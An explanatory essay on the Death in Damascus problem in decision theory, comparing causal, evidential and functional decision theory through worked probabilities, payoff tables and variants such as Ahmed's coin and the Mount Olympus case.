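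Being undecided doesn't solve the causal decision theorist's problem. Suppose the man begins by thinking it equally likely that he will stay or flee. Then q is 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, so he leans towards staying. Once he is 80% confident that he will stay, q is about 0.21. Staying is now worth about 2.1 and fleeing about 6.9, so he starts to lean towards fleeing. Leaning towards either act makes the other look better, which is called decision instability. Armendt describes the same back-and-forth for the original version, in which the journey doesn't reduce the value of fleeing.

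The problem doesn't require a 99% reliable predictor. With these payoffs, the two acts are worth the same when q is 0.45. A man who is sure he will stay sets q equal to the predictor's error rate, so fleeing looks better to him whenever that rate is below 45%. Any predictor that is right more than 55% of the time about both cities will therefore unsettle him. Gibbard and Harper's "highly reliable" predictions only make the predicament more vivid.

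### Ratifiable acts and the 1978 verdict

Decision theorists call an act ratifiable if it still looks best once a person is sure of doing it. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable for the man, because once he is sure he will do one, he would rather do the other.

Ratifiability was introduced by Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of evidential decision theory. As Brian Skyrms explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the act that would be the best news is not always the best choice, and he added the ratifiability test to handle them. In Newcomb's problem, a person who is sure he will take both boxes expects the closed one to be empty, and he still prefers $1,000 to nothing. A person who is sure he will take only the closed box expects it to hold $1 million, but he would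 rather have the extra $1,000 as well. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable act, and Jeffrey could recommend it without giving up his evidential formula. In Death in Damascus, however, neither city is a ratifiable choice.

Gibbard and Harper did not regard this instability as a defect in causal decision theory. Khan reports that they considered it the correct answer, because neither choice is ratifiable. The term "ratifiable" must be Khan's, since Jeffrey didn't introduce it until 1983, in the second edition of his book, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. If choosing either city gives the man evidence that the other is better, a theory that settled permanently on one city would leave out evidence he has.

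This is a good defence of the theory as a description of his predicament, because each time he changes his mind, he is responding correctly to what he believes at that moment. It is less satisfying as advice, because he has to be in one city or the other tomorrow and it doesn't tell him which to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes the middle position that the case does not refute causal decision theory but shows that the theory needs extending.

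For many years Harper defended ratifiability as a requirement on rational choice. In his 2022 chapter he says that recent arguments have led him to consider giving up the requirement, though he still has reservations. Without it, the fact that neither city passes the test would no longer show that choosing either one is irrational.

### Would the other city have saved him?

The instability depends on the claim that the man would live if he went to the city he is not going to. Dorst's paper is about Newcomb's problem, but its argument also casts doubt on this claim. Dorst thinks a reliable predictor must be right in nearly all the similar situations that might have arisen, as well as in the actual one. Philosophers often use such situations to judge counterfactuals. To find out what would have happened if a person had taken one box, they look at the most similar possible situation in which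 he does. If the predictor is right there too, it has predicted one box and the million dollars is inside. Dorst concludes that with a sufficiently reliable predictor, Gibbard and Harper's formula favours taking one box, as the evidential formula does.

The same reasoning would remove the problem in Damascus. If a man flees and dies in Aleppo, then in the most similar situation in which he stays, Death has predicted that he will stay, and he dies in Damascus. Staying would be worth 0 and fleeing -1 whatever the man expected to do, so he should stay and would have no reason to change his mind.

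Gibbard and Harper avoid this result by treating the prediction as causally independent of the choice, which they define to mean that the prediction would have been the same whichever act the person chose. Dorst argues that this definition is faulty, using the example of a man whose only chance ever to visit the zoo is today. If he went, it would have been true a year ago that he was one year away from going to the zoo, but not if he stayed away. His choice makes a difference to a fact about last year without causing anything to happen then.

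The example does show that counterfactual dependence can occur without causation, but the fact about last year is peculiar because it is really a fact about today, described from a year back. The entry in Death's book is an ordinary past event, and causal decision theorists hold such events fixed when they ask what would happen if someone acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person at the edge of a cliff, who should not suppose that if she jumped she would have a parachute. Even if she is the sort of person who would jump only with a parachute on, that doesn't help her if she isn't wearing one. The man in Damascus would make a similar mistake if he reasoned that the entry would have been different had he chosen differently.

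Dorst leaves causal decision theorists the choice of accepting a theory much closer to the evidential one or doing without counterfactuals. Skyrms proposed a formula without counterfactuals, which starts with the facts a person cannot influence and weights each by how probable he thinks it is. Armendt applies it to Death in Damascus, where the possible facts are that the book lists Damascus or that it lists Aleppo, and the man's decision is as unstable as before.

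English allows two ways of saying what would have happened if the man who died in Aleppo had stayed in Damascus. If we keep Death's appointment book as it was and change only where the man slept, he would have lived. If we instead imagine him as a man who stays put, Death would have foreseen that and met him at home.

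## Should the man flee? Answers from decision theory

Gibbard and Harper thought the man was right to waver. Later philosophers have tried to give him more definite advice.

### Deliberating until the cities look equal

Skyrms, who proposed the version of causal decision theory without counterfactuals, also worked out how the wavering might end. In his 1990 book on rational deliberation, a person starts with some probability of doing each act. He calculates what each act is worth, becomes a little more inclined towards the better one, revises his beliefs to reflect that inclination and calculates again. As Khan presents the model, the person's inclination shifts at a rate proportional to the difference in worth between the acts, so the shift slows as their values get closer and stops when they are equal.

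With the payoffs used earlier, this happens when q, the probability that Death will be in Aleppo, is 0.45. Let f be the probability that the man will flee. If Death's predictions are right 99% of the time, he will be in Aleppo either because the man flees and Death foresaw it, or because the man stays and Death got it wrong:

q = 0.99f + 0.01(1 - f) = 0.01 + 0.98f

Setting q to 0.45 gives f = 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449. The man's deliberation ends with him slightly more inclined to stay than to flee. Khan gives 0.474, but this is 9/19, the value of q in a table where dying in Aleppo counts as 0 instead of -1. Her main argument doesn't depend on the number.

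If the man has a chance device, he can turn this state of mind into a mixed act by using the device to go to Aleppo with probability 0.449. Khan points out that this is the man's only ratifiable option. If he used a coin that kept him in Damascus 60% of the time, for example, he would think Death more likely to be there and would rather flee.

Without a device, it is less clear what he should do. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a disagreement between two philosophers who built on Skyrms's model. Frank Arntzenius thinks causal decision theory settles only what the man should believe about his own choice, not where he should go. James Joyce thinks he may go to either city, since they now look equally good. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Soares and Levinstein (2017) argued that he should choose with a mental coin whose odds match his beliefs.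 They reasoned that a person who often faced such choices and always expected to stay about half the time should stay about half the time. Otherwise he would be ignoring evidence about himself.

Joyce's answer fits the calculation best, because a theory that rates two acts equally gives no reason to forbid either. But as soon as the man sets off for Aleppo, he has new evidence that Death is there and will want to turn back. The web page *Death in Damascus* raises this objection. Joyce can reply that the man used all the evidence he had when he chose, and that the evidence from the choice itself came too late to help.

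The same page has a harder objection. Suppose that, as part of the same decision, the man can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he survives. At the resting point, he thinks there is a 45% chance that Death is in Aleppo and a 55% chance that he is in Damascus. The ticket looks like a bargain by the causal calculation, whichever city he picks. But that calculation doesn't use the odds he expects to face. He would put his chance of survival at 1%, which makes the ticket worth 11 cents.

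### Staying to save the journey

An evidential decision theorist doesn't waver. Staying is the better news, at 0.1 against -0.9, because it saves the man the journey.

Causal decision theorists reply that the man's choice can't change the entry in the appointment book, yet the two figures rest on different assumptions about that entry. The 0.1 is based on the assumption that the book probably lists Damascus, and the -0.9 on the assumption that it probably lists Aleppo. David Lewis, another founder of causal decision theory, accused the evidential theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news".

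A case that Soares and a colleague published in 2015 illustrates the charge. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she will refuse. She receives the letter. If she pays, she can be sure that her house is sound, so the evidential theory recommends paying, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Staying in Damascus is much more sensible than paying the $1,000, but the same formula recommends both, so even if staying is right, the evidential theory may recommend it for the wrong reason.

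One could keep the causal formula but judge each act by the beliefs the man would have after choosing it. Andy Egan argued for something like this in 2007. The man would then rate staying at 0.1 and fleeing at -0.9, and so stay. But Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* shows that this revised formula gives the same results as the evidential one in every problem, so it is not a compromise between the two. If the man flees, the counterfactual "if he were to flee, Death would be in Aleppo" is true exactly when Death is in Aleppo, so the two statements are equally probable given that he flees. Gibbard and Harper had proved a version of this result in their 1978 paper. Anyone who uses the revised formula to justify staying in Damascus must also take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

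Other philosophers have tried to show that evidential reasoning can reach the same answers as causal reasoning. Ellery Eells argued that a predictor's forecast and a person's choice both result from that person's beliefs and desires. If the man in Damascus fully knew his own beliefs and desires, he would learn nothing more about the entry in the book from his choice. Simon Huttegger built a model in which the choice gradually becomes weaker evidence of the prediction as the person deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential reasoner in his model ends up taking both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would.

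Khan applied Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus to see whether it would lead to the causal resting point. The man begins with two probabilities that Death will be in Aleppo, 0.01 if he stays and 0.99 if he flees, and they move together as he deliberates. For an evidential decision theorist, staying is worth 10 times the first probability and fleeing is worth 9 minus 10 times the second, so the acts are equally good only when the two probabilities add up to 0.9.

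Khan thinks the probabilities would most plausibly meet at their average, each moving the same distance, so their total never changes. Here the total is 1, so staying always looks better and the man ends up certain to stay. If the total had started below 0.9, he would have ended up certain to flee, and at exactly 0.9 he would have remained as undecided as he was at the start. From any other starting total, he could reach the causal resting point only if the probabilities met in some other way, and at just the right speed relative to the changes in his inclination. Khan considers this forced.

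Her result counts against a general reconciliation of the two theories. The model also has the man believe he has an even chance of surviving in Damascus, even though he is certain to stay there, because his two probabilities meet at 0.5. That belief is hard to reconcile with a Death who correctly predicts 99% of the people who stay.

### Ahmed's coin

The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends evidential decision theory, as Weirich (2015) notes in a review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed added a merchant to the story. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin that sends the man to Aleppo on heads and keeps him in Damascus on tails. The journey is free. Death can predict whether the man will buy the toss and, if he doesn't, where he will go, but Death can't predict how the coin will land.

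Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets out Ahmed's proof that causal decision theory never recommends paying to let a coin choose the city. If survival is worth 10 and q is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10q and going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 - q). These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more. The coin has a half chance of sending the man to wherever Death is, so it is worth 5 minus the fee. However small the fee, at least one of the cities is worth more than the coin.

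Ahmed thinks this is plainly wrong, since the coin raises the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to a half. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the coin costs $1 and the man values his life at $1 million. Their causal decision theorist turns the coin down, saying "I'd rather take my chances with certain death".

Lu defends the refusal in a paper written as an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics. Once the man's deliberation reaches the resting point, even he can't foresee what he will choose, so he already has a chance device and needn't buy one. Ahmed's case works only if Death can predict the outcome of this inner device, and Lu doubts that he could. The man's past behaviour would be a poor guide, because he has never been in this position before. Simulating the man's reasoning would take Death only as far as the point where the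 man is undecided.

But something must settle the man's choice, and it could be a process in his brain that Death can observe and he can't. Levinstein and Soares call a coin like this pseudo-random, because it seems random to the man even though Death knows how it will land. The idea seems coherent, and it is enough for Ahmed's argument.

Lu's other argument concerns a footballer taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them. The footballer has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar on the hand. If the goalkeeper watches the footballer's muscles until the last moment, the gadget is clearly worth using. In a second version, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the footballer walks onto the pitch, and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget is now useless because the prediction has already been made, and that Ahmed's readers confuse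 Death with the first goalkeeper. This won't persuade anyone who agrees with Ahmed, because the second goalkeeper still saves 99% of ordinary penalties and only half of the randomised ones. An evidential decision theorist would therefore accept the scar in both versions.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a better defence in *Dicing with death*, a 2017 blog post that borrows Ahmed's title. He separates four cases: Death can foresee how the coin will land, how the man breaks a tie, both, or neither. The table shows the average payoff for followers of each theory.

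| What Death can foresee | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's case is the third row, the only one in which the evidential decision theorist does better. Even there, Schwarz denies that causal decision theory tells the man to remain undecided. An undecided man expects to die because he knows that Death has foreseen how he will break the tie, so any definite choice looks better to him. But if he is sure he will buy the coin, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo would then give him the same chance of survival for free, so no state of mind is stable.

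To make this more palatable, Schwarz imagines that the fee is the man's arms. Someone about to give up his arms for an even chance of survival might well think that he could walk to Aleppo and have the same chance. Schwarz suggests that causal decision theory either has no answer here or needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. A rule that ranked those states by how good each looks to someone in it would put buying the coin first, which is the verdict Ahmed wanted.

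### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the man should stay, but not for the evidential reason. They expect AI systems to face many such problems because programs are easier to copy and predict than people.

They treat a person's way of making decisions as a fixed procedure that turns beliefs and goals into a choice. An accurate predictor has to work out what the procedure will produce. The prediction and the choice then match for the same reason that two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. According to functional decision theory, one should ask which output of the procedure would have the best results, counting its effect on anyone who predicts it. Levinstein and Soares write this, in slightly simplified notation, as

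U(a) = Σ P(s | do(procedure = a)) × u(a, s)

where a is the act, s is each possible state of the world and u is the value of the outcome. The "do" means that one imagines the procedure producing a, and changes everything that depends on its output to match.

When the man imagines fleeing, he should therefore imagine a book that lists Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death's predictions are perfect, survival is worth $1 million and the journey costs $1,000. The man can't survive either way, so he should stay and save the $1,000. He should also buy Ahmed's coin if he can, because it is the only option that prevents Death from predicting where he will go. The homeowner should throw away the letter about termites, because her decision procedure affects whether the predictor writes to her but not whether she has termites.

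In a paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, Levinstein and Soares also offer a new case against causal decision theory. Death is again a perfect predictor, and the man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free or climb Mount Olympus. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk to the gods, which makes dying there worth $500 after the cost of the climb.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
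|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | -1 | -1 | 500 |

No matter where Death is, Olympus is a worse choice than either city, so a causal decision theorist rules it out, goes to one of the cities and dies with nothing. Functional and evidential decision theorists both climb Olympus and get $500.

Causal decision theorists explain their poor results in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor gave them worse options. This defence is less convincing in the Olympus case. Whatever Death has predicted, at least one city would give the man $1,000, so people who refuse to climb had options as good as those available to people who climb. Causal decision theorists could still say that Death is punishing people for choosing rationally. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what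 people do in it, not on the theory they follow, though they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

How Death makes his predictions matters more to functional decision theory than to the other two. Levinstein and Soares imagine a Newcomb predictor who relies only on eye colour, because 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed functional decision theorist would also take both, since the prediction does not depend on her reasoning. Similarly, if Death wrote "Aleppo" only because camel owners usually flee, the man's decision procedure would not influence the entry, so he would have to hold it fixed, as a causal decision theorist does. Gibbard and Harper say that the predictions are highly reliable, but they don't say what Death bases them on.

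The main objection is that the theory requires people to imagine the impossible. If the man's procedure is a fixed mathematical function that produces "stay", it could not have produced "flee", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equaled anything but 7336. Levinstein and Soares agree that the theory needs an account of what would follow from such impossibilities, and another of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together. They have neither account, but they think the right answers are clear in the cases they discuss.

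Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the complaint that their theory deludes people into thinking they can control mathematics and the past. They reply that causal decision theorists have the same difficulty in a deterministic world, where a person can do only one thing and must imagine doing another. This is a fair reply about control, but a different action is easier to imagine than different mathematics. We can describe a world with a slightly different past in which the man stays at home, but no world contains a sum with a different answer, so it is harder to say what else would be true if one did.

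Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper because serious problems remained after an earlier round. He published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explaining why he thinks the theory is wrong and why it has had difficulty gaining support among academic philosophers.

### Whom does Death warn?

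The man has a decision to make only because Death spoke to him. The page *Death in Damascus* asks how Death chooses whom to warn, a question that Gibbard and Harper leave open. Death can't warn everyone who is about to die. Suppose a roof tile is going to fall on a man in Damascus, but he would flee to Aleppo if warned. Then a warning would save him, and Death's announcement would be false.

On that page, Death speaks only if the person will still die after hearing the warning, and there are two rules for what he does otherwise. Under Rule K, he keeps quiet and lets the person die unwarned. Under Rule L, he keeps quiet and spares the person. Let d be the chance of a fatal accident in Damascus on a given day, a the chance of one in Aleppo and h the chance of one beside a good hospital. A man who lives in Damascus then has roughly these chances of dying that day:

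| What he would do if warned | Rule K | Rule L |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | d | d |
| Flee to Aleppo | d + a | a |
| Go to the hospital | d + h | h |

Under Rule K, he should be someone who stays. If he is someone who flees, accidents in Aleppo kill him after a warning, and accidents in Damascus kill him without one. Under Rule L, he should be someone who goes wherever accidents are rarest, which is probably the hospital. He should still expect to die there if he is warned, but he will be warned less often.

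These rules change Gibbard and Harper's problem, in which Death writes down a city because he expects the man to be there. Here the roof tile will fall in Damascus whatever the man decides. Death's forecast determines only whether the man hears about it and, under Rule L, whether Death spares him. Under that rule, a man who would flee at any warning can live through every accident in Damascus without learning that one was due.
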